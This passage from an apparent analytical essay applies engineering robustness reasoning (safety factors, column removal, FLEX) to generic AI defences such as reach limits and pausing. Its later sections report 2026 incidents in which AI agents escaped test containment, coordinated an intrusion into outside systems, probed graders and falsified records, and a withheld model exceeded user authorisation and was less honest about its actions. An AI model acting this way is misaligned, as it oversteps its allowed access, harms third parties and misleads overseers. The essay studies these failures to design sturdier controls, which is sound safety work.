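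The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally has to show that a new requirement for existing plants would bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies its cost. It required FLEX under an exception for measures needed to ensure adequate protection of the public, so it did not have to show that FLEX met anything like the break-even condition, under which the harm prevented must exceed the cost. In 2019 the commission made the requirement part of its general regulations.

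The commission also considered that complying might make a plant less safe. Any owner who thought it would had 20 days to explain why and to propose either another way of meeting the objective or a schedule for fixing the problem.

### Safety factors

Möller and Hansson sort their principles of engineering safety into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure, and procedural safeguards. The column-removal rule belongs mainly to safe failure, since the rest of the building survives the loss of one part. Safety factors are the most familiar kind of safety reserve, and critics have long called them arbitrary.

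Three hypothetical beams illustrate the complaint. For each beam, load and strength are independent and normally distributed, with equal standard deviations.

| Beam | Average load | Average strength | Standard deviation | Calculated chance of failure | Average strength after an unforeseen 25% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150 | 10 | 1 in 4,900 | 112.5 |
| B | 100 | 150 | 20 | 1 in 26 | 112.5 |
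| C | 100 | 120 | 4 | 1 in 4,900 | 90 |

A and B have the same safety factor, 1.5, but B is far more likely to fail. A and C are equally safe according to the calculation, although C has a safety factor of only 1.2. An engineer who trusts the probabilities would strengthen B and save material by building C instead of A.

Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson argue in *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011) that a calculated probability of failure covers only the kinds of failure the analyst included, whereas a safety factor also gives some protection against the others. For example, if unforeseen corrosion removes a quarter of each beam's strength, A can still carry its average load and C can't, as the last column of the table shows. Doorn and Hansson think engineers should use both methods, since probabilities are useful for setting priorities among safety measures.

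This is a good argument for having a reserve, but it doesn't determine how large the reserve should be. A loss of 40% would bring A down to 90 as well, and someone could use the same reasoning to demand a factor of 2, then 3. In practice, engineers choose the size largely from experience. Builders have used similar materials for similar purposes many times, and a factor that was too low would have led to collapses. An engineer working with a new material has much less experience to draw on, so it is harder to show that the chosen factor isn't arbitrary.

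### Listing damage instead of causes

The three arguments have the same structure, as the table shows.

| Measure | Damage that engineers assume | Why the measure works | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column-removal rule | One column or section of wall is missing | Beams and ties carry the load to other supports | The rest of the building stands, with damage inside a set limit |
| FLEX | All reactors on a site lose power and normal cooling | Portable pumps and generators replace what the plant has lost | Operators can keep the fuel cool indefinitely |
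| Safety factor | Loads are higher, or the structure is weaker, than calculated | Spare strength makes up the difference, whatever its origin | Calculated strength is at least the load multiplied by the factor |

Engineers start by listing the columns a building could lose, because that list is finite and nobody can list everything that might destroy a column. The list also limits their claims to the losses it covers. JCSS's *Annex A*, guidance from an international committee on structural safety, leaves out war and terrorism on the grounds that a sufficiently destructive act can defeat any design.

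The physical explanation matters most for a generic measure. In the running example, the operator simply assumed that G, the generic limit, would halve every unlisted loss. An engineer who models the removal of a column, however, can calculate where its load will go with the same mechanics used to predict how the intact building behaves. The calculation can be wrong, but other engineers can check it, and laboratories can test the parts.

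British engineers were removing columns in their calculations decades before info-gap theory or Robust Decision Making existed, so neither step came from formal robustness theory. The test has more in common with both methods, because it sets a requirement and accepts any design that meets it. Like Wald's rule, it is also a worst-case test, applied to a short list. A building that survives eleven of the twelve removals fails, even though its success rate is 92%.

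The column rule can even be written as an info-gap model. The horizon of uncertainty is the number of missing columns, starting from zero for an intact building. The sets are nested, since allowing for two missing columns includes the cases with one or none. A building's robustness is the largest number of columns it can lose, in any combination, and still stand. The rule requires a robustness of at least 1. Sniedovich's criticism applies here too, because the score doesn't measure how the building would handle damage further from the intact state. But engineers have a much better reason to start from an intact building than the operator has to start from her guess about *u*, her losses from unlisted hazards.

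The translation doesn't explain why the required number is 1 instead of 2 or 3. That number is a compromise between cost and the size of accidents people expect, and it can't be derived from robustness theory. The cost can be high enough to matter. In 2024 the Department of Defense stopped requiring owners to strengthen existing buildings against progressive collapse, though the reason it gave was consistency with another of its standards.

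### How the measures have performed

Most of the evidence comes from buildings without this protection. In 1995, a bomb destroyed part of the Alfred P. Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. According to the Department of Defense, most of them died because the structure collapsed, not from the blast itself. The bombing is strong evidence that preventing the spread of damage can save many lives, but weaker evidence for the column-removal rule. Investigators concluded that the bomb had destroyed three of the large ground-floor columns, so a check that removed them one at a time would not have covered the damage.

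The Pentagon did better on 11 September 2001. The American Society of Civil Engineers found that the aircraft had destroyed or badly damaged about 50 columns on the first floor. Most of the structure above stayed up for about 20 minutes, which gave people time to leave before a section fell. The society attributed this to the short spans, the closely tied beams and the tough columns. The architects had designed the building in 1941, long before rules on progressive collapse existed, so this is evidence for the physical reasoning behind the rules but doesn't show how well the rules work.

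Successes under the rules are probably under-reported. A block of flats that loses a wall and stays standing gets much less attention than one that collapses, and few researchers would compare it with a similar building without ties.

Nuclear regulators have had a clear failure because their list of damage states was incomplete. After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for the loss of cooling without tying the preparations to one cause. But those plans assumed damage to part of a single reactor unit, and at Fukushima several units lost several safety functions at once. The commission had allowed for unlisted causes but not for this kind of damage, an omission that FLEX corrects. No American plant has since lost power and cooling at every reactor on its site, so the FLEX equipment has been used in drills but not tested in such an emergency.

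An example from Fukushima supports the emphasis on diverse equipment. The only emergency generator that still supplied power after the tsunami was an air-cooled one at Unit 6. Operators shared its output with Unit 5, and the fuel in both units survived. It also helped that both reactors had been shut down before the earthquake and needed less cooling.

Even a well-justified measure protects people only if it is in place when an accident happens. In 2017, safety checks on the Ledbury Estate in south London, which has the same type of construction as Ronan Point, found that nobody had carried out the strengthening required after the 1968 collapse.

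## What would a robustness argument for a generic AI defence have to show?

Structural engineers can defend the column-removal rule because they can calculate how the rest of a building will behave without a column. An operator who wants to limit what an AI agent can reach needs the same kind of argument. (An AI agent acts through software tools, for example by opening files, sending messages or making payments.) Several writers have applied ideas from Robust Decision Making to AI, but they mostly recommend a way of planning, so the argument for a particular defence still has to be made.

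### What people have proposed for AI

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers concentrate on preventing harm and neglect the response when prevention fails. Their safety policies contain triggers, such as a level of dangerous capability at which the developer must add safeguards or withhold a model, but each company sets its own triggers and sorts them by type of hazard. Mengesha argues that this misses cases such as a cyberattack that goes on to disrupt safety procedures in a biology laboratory, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. He adds that even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain everything. For example, if a safeguard has a 99% chance of stopping each serious attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has only a 37% chance of stopping a hundred in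 a row.

Mengesha recommends RDM as an alternative to policies that depend on a forecast, but he doesn't carry out an RDM analysis. His evidence comes mainly from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure. He proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to a set of scenarios, what would trigger each response, and what resources they would commit. The register could reveal that two organisations are each relying on the other to act. It would not measure how much harm any response prevents, and Mengesha accepts that the list of scenarios might be too narrow.

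*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments choose what to prepare by two criteria, value across many possible futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones, and names RDM as a suitable method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises planners to stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for demanding scenarios, because those preparations often work well in milder ones. But a defence that works in a disaster can still fail in a milder scenario, so it needs testing there too. In the running example, the late shutdown (T) copes with very large unlisted losses but fails when they are just above 5.

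Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, start from the premise that small faults in connected systems can cause large failures elsewhere. They criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, which excludes many of the risks that concern them. They want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, and to revise their measures later. They compare this to a lockdown, which does the most good before an epidemic has spread, when people know least about it. This is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't identify the right action. They also argue, more usefully for a reach limit, that an AI system with few connections to other systems probably poses less severe risks, since its failures have fewer ways to spread.

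Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a framework for public bodies that should stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, with controls that tighten automatically when a chosen warning sign appears. Three rates of progress make a very small ensemble of futures. Drescher (2026), in the forum post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, proposes an open-source model that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios, so that think tanks could look for the ones in which their policies fail. Earlier forum posts had suggested simulating developers, regulators and users as separate agents, each with its own aims. Exploratory modeling is older than RDM. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), a RAND paper, defines it as using computational experiments to reason about very uncertain systems,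 and distinguishes it from building a model to predict what a system will do.

Completed analyses are much harder to find than proposals. Xavier says he offers no original empirical test of his framework, and as of June 2026 Drescher knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance. Ziosi and colleagues list several techniques, including cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and RDM, that a developer could use to choose between releasing, delaying and restricting a system. They consider the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI "largely untested". They are particularly doubtful about cost-benefit analysis, which works poorly with high uncertainty and with harms that nobody can quantify.

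### The argument in six premises

Suppose the operator runs an agent that answers customers' questions about their bills. She wants to limit it to the tools it needs for that job. It could open at most 50 customer records an hour, pay small refunds, and send messages only to the customer it is serving. (The details are invented, like the numbers in the running example.) A robustness argument for this limit would run as follows:

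1. The operator will accept a loss of at most *L* over a stated period.
2. Any harm that could push the loss above *L* would occur through one of a known set of effects, such as leaked records or wrongful payments.
3. For each of these effects, there is a reason why the limit reduces the loss, whatever made the agent cause it.
4. Evidence shows that the reduction is large enough in the conditions in which the agent will run.
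5. The cost of the limit is acceptable, including any harm that it causes.
6. No affordable alternative meets the requirement over a wider range of conditions.

If all six premises are true and robust satisficing is a reasonable way to choose, the operator should adopt the limit. Mogensen and Thorstad left open whether robust satisficing is reasonable, but a practical operator will have more trouble with the premises.

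### A requirement that refers to harm

Other industries state their requirements as a chance of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

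Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These define when a developer should add safeguards, but not how much harm would be acceptable afterwards, so an analyst has no value to use for *L*.

Some developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. This gives the analyst a number, but the baseline can move. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, the accepted risk nearly doubles after seven releases. An operator who wants to know whether a defence is good enough should therefore define *L* in terms of harm and keep it constant.

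She can base the requirement on facts such as her reserves, her insurance or her legal duties to customers. RDM and info-gap theory both take the requirement as an input, although an analyst can use either to show how the choice changes as *L* changes. She also has to decide whose losses count. If *L* is the loss that would bankrupt her company, a leak that ruins a thousand customers but costs the company little could still meet the requirement.

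### A list of effects

The second premise replaces the endless list of causes with a list of effects, as engineers do when they list columns. For an AI agent, the obvious starting point is its list of permissions. The operator can look up which databases, accounts and tools the agent can use, and another engineer can check her work.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, many developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do or is inclined to do, and cover less systematically how people deploy it and what it can connect to. The company that deploys an agent usually knows more about those connections than the developer does, so it may have to list them itself.

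A list of permissions still doesn't cover harm that reaches people through the agent's ordinary output. The billing agent could give a customer bad advice without opening any file it shouldn't. Harm can also build up over many conversations that each look acceptable. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the test case of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They challenge the claim that the company could take the agent down in time, partly because the agent's code may already be in shipped products.

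To deal with such harms honestly, the operator must either add them to the list and find another defence against them, or say that her argument doesn't cover them. RDM workshops may help her think of effects she has missed, and scenario discovery can show which of the listed effects cause most of the failures, but neither can establish that the list is complete.

### Why the limit should work

In the running example, G removed a fixed share of every unlisted loss. A real reach limit is more likely to cap losses, and other people can check the explanation for a cap.

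The billing agent can open 50 records an hour. If staff always notice a leak within eight hours and can then stop the agent, it can expose at most 400 records. This limit is the same whether an intruder took over the agent, a programmer made a mistake, or the model behaved unexpectedly.

The cap's effectiveness also depends on the size of the leak. It prevents 80% of the loss from a leak that would otherwise have exposed 2,000 records, 20% if the leak would have exposed 500, and nothing if it would have exposed 300. In this respect the cap is most useful against the large, unfamiliar losses that people want a generic measure for.

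Applied to the running example, a cap can do better than any fixed share below 100%. With *v*, the loss from the listed hazard, at 10, G costs 1 and leaves a listed loss of 5. If the limit also holds all other losses to at most *k*, the total loss is:

6 + the smaller of *u* and *k*

With *L* at 12, the operator meets her requirement for every possible *u* as long as *k* is 6 or less. She no longer has to guess how large an unlisted loss could be, but she does have to make sure that no loss gets around the cap. If *k* is 4, she can tolerate losses of up to 2 that bypass it.

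Her figure of 400 records therefore depends on the agent being unable to exceed its hourly allowance and on staff noticing within eight hours. A fault that also silences the alarms would break the second condition. Removing a connection gives a stronger reason to trust that a limit will hold than blocking the connection with a software check. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard order of preference in safety engineering, which puts inherently safe design before guards and protective devices because even a well-designed guard can fail or people can get around it. Giving an agent no network connection is inherently safe design, while filtering its network requests is a guard.

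The reasoning in this premise comes from computer security and engineering. Analysts who use RDM or info-gap theory put the result into their model, usually as a loss formula, and their ranking can be no better than that formula.

### How effective must the limit be?

Some effects have no natural cap, so the operator may still need to work with a share. Let *r* be the share of *u* that G prevents, in place of the half assumed so far. With *v* at 10, the losses are:

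total loss under S = 2 + *u*

total loss under G = 6 + (1 − *r*)*u*

If the requirement is 12, the filter S tolerates *u* up to 10, and G tolerates *u* up to 6/(1 − *r*). G therefore tolerates a larger *u* than S only if *r* is greater than 0.4.

| Share of *u* that G prevents, *r* | Largest *u* that G tolerates | Largest *u* that S tolerates | More robust measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | S |
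| 0.2 | 7.5 | 10 | S |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 | equal |
| 0.5 | 12 | 10 | G |
| 0.8 | 30 | 10 | G |

The threshold has a simple explanation. By choosing G, the operator gives up 4 units of protection against the listed hazard. At the point where S is about to fail, *u* is 10, so G has to prevent more than 4 of those 10 units to be worth the exchange. For other requirements above 6, the condition is:

*r* > 4 ÷ (*L* − 2)

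G has to prevent more than two-thirds of the unlisted loss under a tighter requirement of 8, but only more than a fifth under a looser one of 22.

This result is useful because she can ask whether the limit prevents at least 40% of unlisted losses without knowing how likely those losses are. But she cannot get the answer from the calculation, or from RDM. An analyst using RDM could include many values of *r* in the ensemble, and would find that G does better in the futures where *r* is high.

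Treating *r* as known also overstates G's robustness. Suppose she estimates *r* at 0.5 and allows it to fall short of this estimate by the same fraction *α* by which *u* may exceed its estimate of 2. Once *α* reaches 1, the worst case includes a limit that does nothing, and G then tolerates *u* only up to 6. Its info-gap robustness falls from 5 to 2. S does not act on *u*, so its robustness is still 4, and it is now more robust than G.

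The filter might also work less well than expected, but S is still more robust than G when the operator allows for this. If she allows the same fractional error in everything that either measure is supposed to prevent, S has a robustness of about 0.73 and G about 0.65. Assuming equal errors favours G, because she can test a filter against the hazard it was built for.

She would need evidence that *r* can't be below 0.4 to make G more robust again in the first of these two calculations. If she could show that *r* is at least 0.45, for instance, G would tolerate *u* up to about 10.9.

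### Where the evidence would come from

For established technologies, engineers can often judge a safety measure by its record. Ziosi and colleagues say this kind of evidence is severely limited for frontier AI, because many controls are recent and some have no sustained record of use. They also report that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, depends heavily on the testers' skill and regularly misses failures before release. In one public competition, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Those attacks are a good reason to want a limit that holds even when the model misbehaves, but they don't show that any particular limit will hold.

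A company that builds on someone else's model faces a further difficulty. Barrett and colleagues found that developers do not currently provide a safety case for the model itself, though customers would benefit from having one to use as part of their own. The operator can still test her own limit, since she controls the agent's permissions.

Suppose a test team sets off 20 different faults, each of which would cause the same loss without the limit, and the limit completely contains 13 of them. If the limit could contain only 40% of such faults, it would contain 13 or more about 2% of the time. Twenty tests are therefore enough to cast doubt on a containment rate below 40%, provided the unlisted hazards resemble the tested faults.

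Meeting that proviso is much harder than doing the arithmetic. If the limit contains 65% of the faults testers think of but only 30% of the hazards nobody has thought of, more tests of the same kind will make the operator more confident in the wrong answer.

She could improve the tests by bringing in people who have not seen her list of hazards or the design of the limit. They would invent their own faults, and she would count only those that weren't on her list. This would measure how well the limit works against hazards its designers missed, which is close to what she wants to know. The outsiders may share the designers' blind spots, though, especially if they trained in the same field. Real incidents at other companies would help, because nobody had to imagine them.

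She should also ask whether a single value of *r* is accurate enough for her decision. Barrett and colleagues call a simplification that is true enough for its purpose a "felicitous falsehood", a term they borrow from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. If the tests suggest that *r* varies between 0.5 and 0.9 from one type of harm to another, treating it as 0.5 doesn't change her choice at a requirement of 12, because G is more robust throughout that range. If it varies between 0.1 and 0.9, the average could hide the one type of harm that would ruin her.

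### Cost, and who pays it

The operator can measure part of the limit's downside directly. She could run the agent on a thousand past requests with and without the limit, and count how many it fails to complete because it can't reach something. She would then have to add the staff time spent on those requests and an allowance for harm the limit causes, such as a customer being unable to get an urgent refund.

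The cost may also change after the decision. If the limit gets in the way too often, staff may grant exceptions until the agent can reach nearly as much as before. The measured cost and *r* would then both fall. A test of the limit on its first day is therefore weak evidence about its effectiveness a year later, and the operator would need to keep checking which permissions the agent has.

Whether the cost is acceptable depends on who would otherwise bear the loss. Mengesha argues that companies invest too little in robustness because they pay for it themselves while many others benefit. In the earlier break-even example, G prevented a loss of 2 at a cost of 1. If three-quarters of that loss would have fallen on customers and the public, the operator herself saves only 0.5, so she would be better off without the limit. A regulator and a company could therefore both accept the first four premises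 and disagree about the fifth without either being mistaken.

A more burdensome defence is also reasonable where mistakes are permanent. Xavier suggests that public bodies classify their uses of AI partly by whether errors are reversible. On that basis, an agent that pays benefits or deletes records would justify a stricter limit than one that drafts letters for a person to check.

These are ordinary questions of cost, and the two methods do little to answer them. The methods are more useful for testing whether the decision would change if the estimate were wrong. With *r* at 0.5, *v* at 10 and a requirement of 12, G remains more robust than S as long as G's running cost is below 2, so the operator doesn't need an exact figure.

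### Comparing the alternatives

RDM and info-gap theory are methods for comparing options, and that is where they contribute most. An RDM study would show the operator which beliefs, within the ranges she chose, should lead her to prefer which measure.

The analysis can only include the options that somebody proposes. A reach limit will look good beside a single filter, but perhaps less good beside a tighter limit on fewer tools, a rule that a person must approve every payment, or a decision to wait six months. By Mengesha's argument, the list should also include plans for responding after a failure. Some of these options might cost less than the limit and meet the requirement under just as wide a range of conditions.

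The operator should also question the assumption that she can afford only one measure. If she could run both, the filter would remove nine-tenths of the listed loss and the limit would halve what remained. With *v* at 10, the total loss would be:

2 + 0.5 + 0.5*u*

She would then meet her requirement of 12 for any *u* up to 19, compared with up to 12 for G alone and 10 for S alone. This is a large improvement for an extra cost of 1, and an advocate of generic measures might do better to recommend adding the limit to the filter than replacing the filter with it. However, the figure of 19 assumes that whatever defeats one of them leaves the other intact.

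## Where can such an argument fail for AI systems?

Suppose the operator in the running example buys both the filter (S) and the generic limit (G), but both rely on the same login system, and an intruder steals an administrator's password and switches them off. If the loss from the listed hazard, *v*, is 10, her total loss is 2 + 10 + *u*, where *u* is the loss from unlisted hazards. This exceeds the maximum of 12 she set if *u* is above zero.

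The robustness argument for a generic AI defence can also fail if attackers or capable AI systems adapt to the defence, if no available option is safe enough, or if running the defence leads people to neglect known hazards. AI agents escaped their containment environments several times in 2026, and accounts of those incidents provide some evidence on each of these points.

### Defences that fail together

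Suppose two defences each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. Engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for common-cause failure, in which one shared cause defeats several defences. A fraction β of each defence's failures comes from the shared cause, and the rest are independent. If each defence fails with probability *q*, then:

chance that both fail ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

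With *q* at 0.1 and β at 0.2, the shared cause disables both defences 2% of the time. Independent failures coincide another 0.64% of the time (0.08 × 0.08). Both defences therefore fail together about 2.6% of the time, and the shared cause accounts for three-quarters of those failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause, β | Two defences | Three defences | Ten defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
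| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When β is 0.2, adding a third defence with the same weakness lowers the chance of total failure from 2.6% to 2.1%, and adding more defences cannot bring it below 2%. Halving β while keeping only two defences lowers the chance by more than adding the third defence does.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far this problem affects methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. Drawing on the literature, they argue whether each of seven conditions would threaten each of seven techniques. The conditions include a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour, and judging a piece of work turning out to be nearly as hard as doing it.

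In Dung and Mai's table, training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it on another AI system's ratings share five of the seven weaknesses. Both methods fit into the same standard training process and rely on judging being easier than doing. The table gives only one shared weakness for AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty. That weakness is that a model may behave well in training but generalise dangerously to new situations.

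Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose an existing defence fails 10% of the time. Adding a second defence that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first one does, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

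Their comparison doesn't give a value for β, because it records whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how often it would. They call the analysis exploratory, and their text and table are inconsistent in places. For example, in the table they mark iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, as safe from early deception, but in the text they write that the technique may be prone to it.

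Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and other controls on systems that are already trained. Defenders of generic measures can therefore reasonably reply that these measures work differently from training. A model that fakes good behaviour can defeat a method based on ratings, but it can't use a network connection that doesn't exist. However, two generic measures can share a weakness, as they did in the most serious incident of 2026.

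### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. To measure what the agents could do, it ran them in isolated environments with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

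Three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but both barriers depended on the same internal service, so this was a common-cause failure. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is to make security controls independent of one another.

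OpenAI staff had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. A security alert led its staff to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

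It is less clear what limited the harm. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then. Some agents also declined to join the attack, but neither their refusal nor the drop in activity shows that a safeguard worked.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents involving the company's models. In three, models reached real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. In the fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities, which left containment as the main protection in the first three cases.

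On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports.

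A delay like this matters for any defence that depends on stopping a system in time. For example, the billing agent can open 50 customer records an hour. It can expose about 12 records if staff stop it after 15 minutes, but about 137 if it runs for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt research models within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Research teams no longer have to provide their own shutdown mechanism, which removes many chances for error. But a fault in the central control could affect every team at once.

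### Hazards that respond to the defence

Analysts who use Robust Decision Making or info-gap theory usually assume that the uncertain quantities in their models don't respond to the option chosen, so they test every option against the same futures or the same uncertainty sets. This assumption holds for a flood, which does not get higher because an engineer has built a wall. It can fail for an attacker, who can look at the defence before choosing how to attack.

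Suppose an attacker could cause losses of 12 if neither measure were in place, and currently causes 10 through the listed hazard and 2 in other ways. The 10 and 2 are the operator's original estimates of *v* and *u*. The attacker can shift effort between the two routes, or use a third of it to defeat the generic limit.

| Attacker's response | Loss under S | Loss under G | Loss under both |
|---|---|---|---|
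| Carries on as before | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Moves everything to unlisted routes | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Also defeats the limit, at a cost of a third of the effort | no limit to defeat | 9 | 10 |

The filter looks best of the single measures if the attacker doesn't adapt, but it is useless once the attacker stops using the route it guards. The generic limit loses less of its value because it covers both routes. Even if the attacker defeats it, the loss is only 9, because defeating it uses up effort. If the attacker could defeat it without effort, the loss would be 13 under G and 14 under both measures.

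In info-gap terms, the family of sets U(*α*) is now different for each option. A horizon of 3 under S and a horizon of 3 under G no longer describe the same conditions, so an option with a larger horizon can't necessarily withstand more. This dependence on the option also violates a condition of Ben-Haim's simplest proxy theorem. In Robust Decision Making, regret becomes hard to define, because it compares two options in the same future and the choice of option changes the future.

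An analyst can repair the definitions by treating the attacker's way of responding as the uncertain fact, so that each future specifies what the attacker would do against every option. This works, but the number of futures grows quickly. With three possible attacks, there are 9 patterns of response to two options and 59,049 to ten. These patterns also leave out any attack that nobody has thought of.

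The problem is now a game, because the result depends on two parties who each take the other's choices into account. The operator moves first and the attacker sees her choice, so she should judge each measure by the loss after the attacker's best reply. Real attackers have aims of their own, unlike Nature in Sniedovich's proof, which always picks the worst case for the decision-maker. If the attacker in the table gains whatever the operator loses, excluding her running costs, and an attack costs 10 to mount, then attacking is profitable against the filter, where it gains 12 before that cost, but not against the limit, where it gains at most 8. The attacker therefore doesn't attack an operator who uses the limit, and G's loss is just its running cost of 1.

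The possibility that attackers will adapt can strengthen the case for a generic measure. An operator who expects attackers to get around whatever she blocks has good reason to prefer broad protection, as long as it is hard to defeat.

The July incident illustrates how AI agents can adapt. Early in the month, OpenAI repaired the affected service and closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found others within days. They also tried to work out how OpenAI scored the test, to make cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages, all small-scale, in about 7% of the agent records they examined. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they prolonged the harm by continuing the attack because they wrongly inferred that the scorer would check how they got it.

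Training can produce the same effect even if the model doesn't plan it. If a model is rewarded partly for what it writes in its reasoning, training will favour models whose reasoning looks harmless, whatever they then do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend hiding that reasoning from the automated graders used in training. The guidelines also recommend storing agents' records in a form that nobody can alter.

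### When no option meets the requirement

Suppose a regulator orders the operator to keep her loss to 3 or less. At her best estimates, she would lose 4 with the filter, 7 with the limit and 3.5 with both. All three options break the requirement even if her estimates are correct, so all three have an info-gap robustness of zero. The method therefore doesn't rank them, although she would lose twice as much with the limit alone as with both measures.

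Counting futures still produces a ranking, but not a helpful one. In the first ensemble of twelve futures from the earlier example, S keeps the loss to 3 or less in three futures, and G does so in none. The value of *u* is zero in all three. The filter ranks higher only if unlisted hazards cause no harm, which is the assumption the operator was trying to avoid.

She could relax the requirement until an option passes. Running both measures would pass first, when the requirement reaches 3.5. Relaxing the requirement is sensible if the losses are sums of money she can afford. If they are deaths, getting a ranking is not a good enough reason to accept more of them.

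Or she could choose not to launch the service. If this costs her a fixed 2.5 in lost profit, her loss stays within the limit of 3 however large *u* is, so her robustness is unlimited. Info-gap theory then supports not deploying, but only because the model assigns not deploying a fixed cost. If a less careful competitor would take her customers, or if people would go without something they need, the loss from not deploying is also uncertain and needs its own estimate and horizon of uncertainty.

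An operator whose service is already running may not have this option. In an earlier example, shutting down led to a loss of 12.8 in every future, so it would fail a loss limit of 3, as would every other option. She then needs a different rule, such as choosing the smallest expected loss or the smallest worst-case loss. She may also find that her limit combined harm to other people with her own losses, which she should have kept separate. She can always meet a limit on harm to others by closing the service, as long as closing it doesn't hurt anyone.

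Developers do sometimes withhold a model that falls short. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company decided not to release. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. This resembles applying a requirement, although OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor and not with a fixed level of harm. The decision was also fairly easy, since OpenAI could still offer the previous model.

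### Pausing as a generic measure

Pausing training is about as generic as a safety measure can be. A developer can do it without knowing what is wrong, and while the pause lasts, it prevents every hazard that comes from the paused activity, including those nobody has thought of. A pause is also easier to reverse than most safety measures.

The hazards return when work restarts after a pause, so any benefit over the whole programme comes from the work done during the pause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training programme needs twelve months and has a 1% chance of a serious incident each month, for a total chance of about 11%. Pausing for a month in the middle leaves the total at 11%, because the programme still needs twelve months of training. If the developer uses the pause to halve the monthly risk for the remaining six months, the total falls to about 9%.

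OpenAI's record in 2026 fits this description. In August it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. Staff used the time to strengthen and test the research environments. A model in training still reached the internet in September, but monitors caught the breach in 15 minutes, whereas in July agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them. OpenAI paused again, for 11 days, and resumed training on 1 October.

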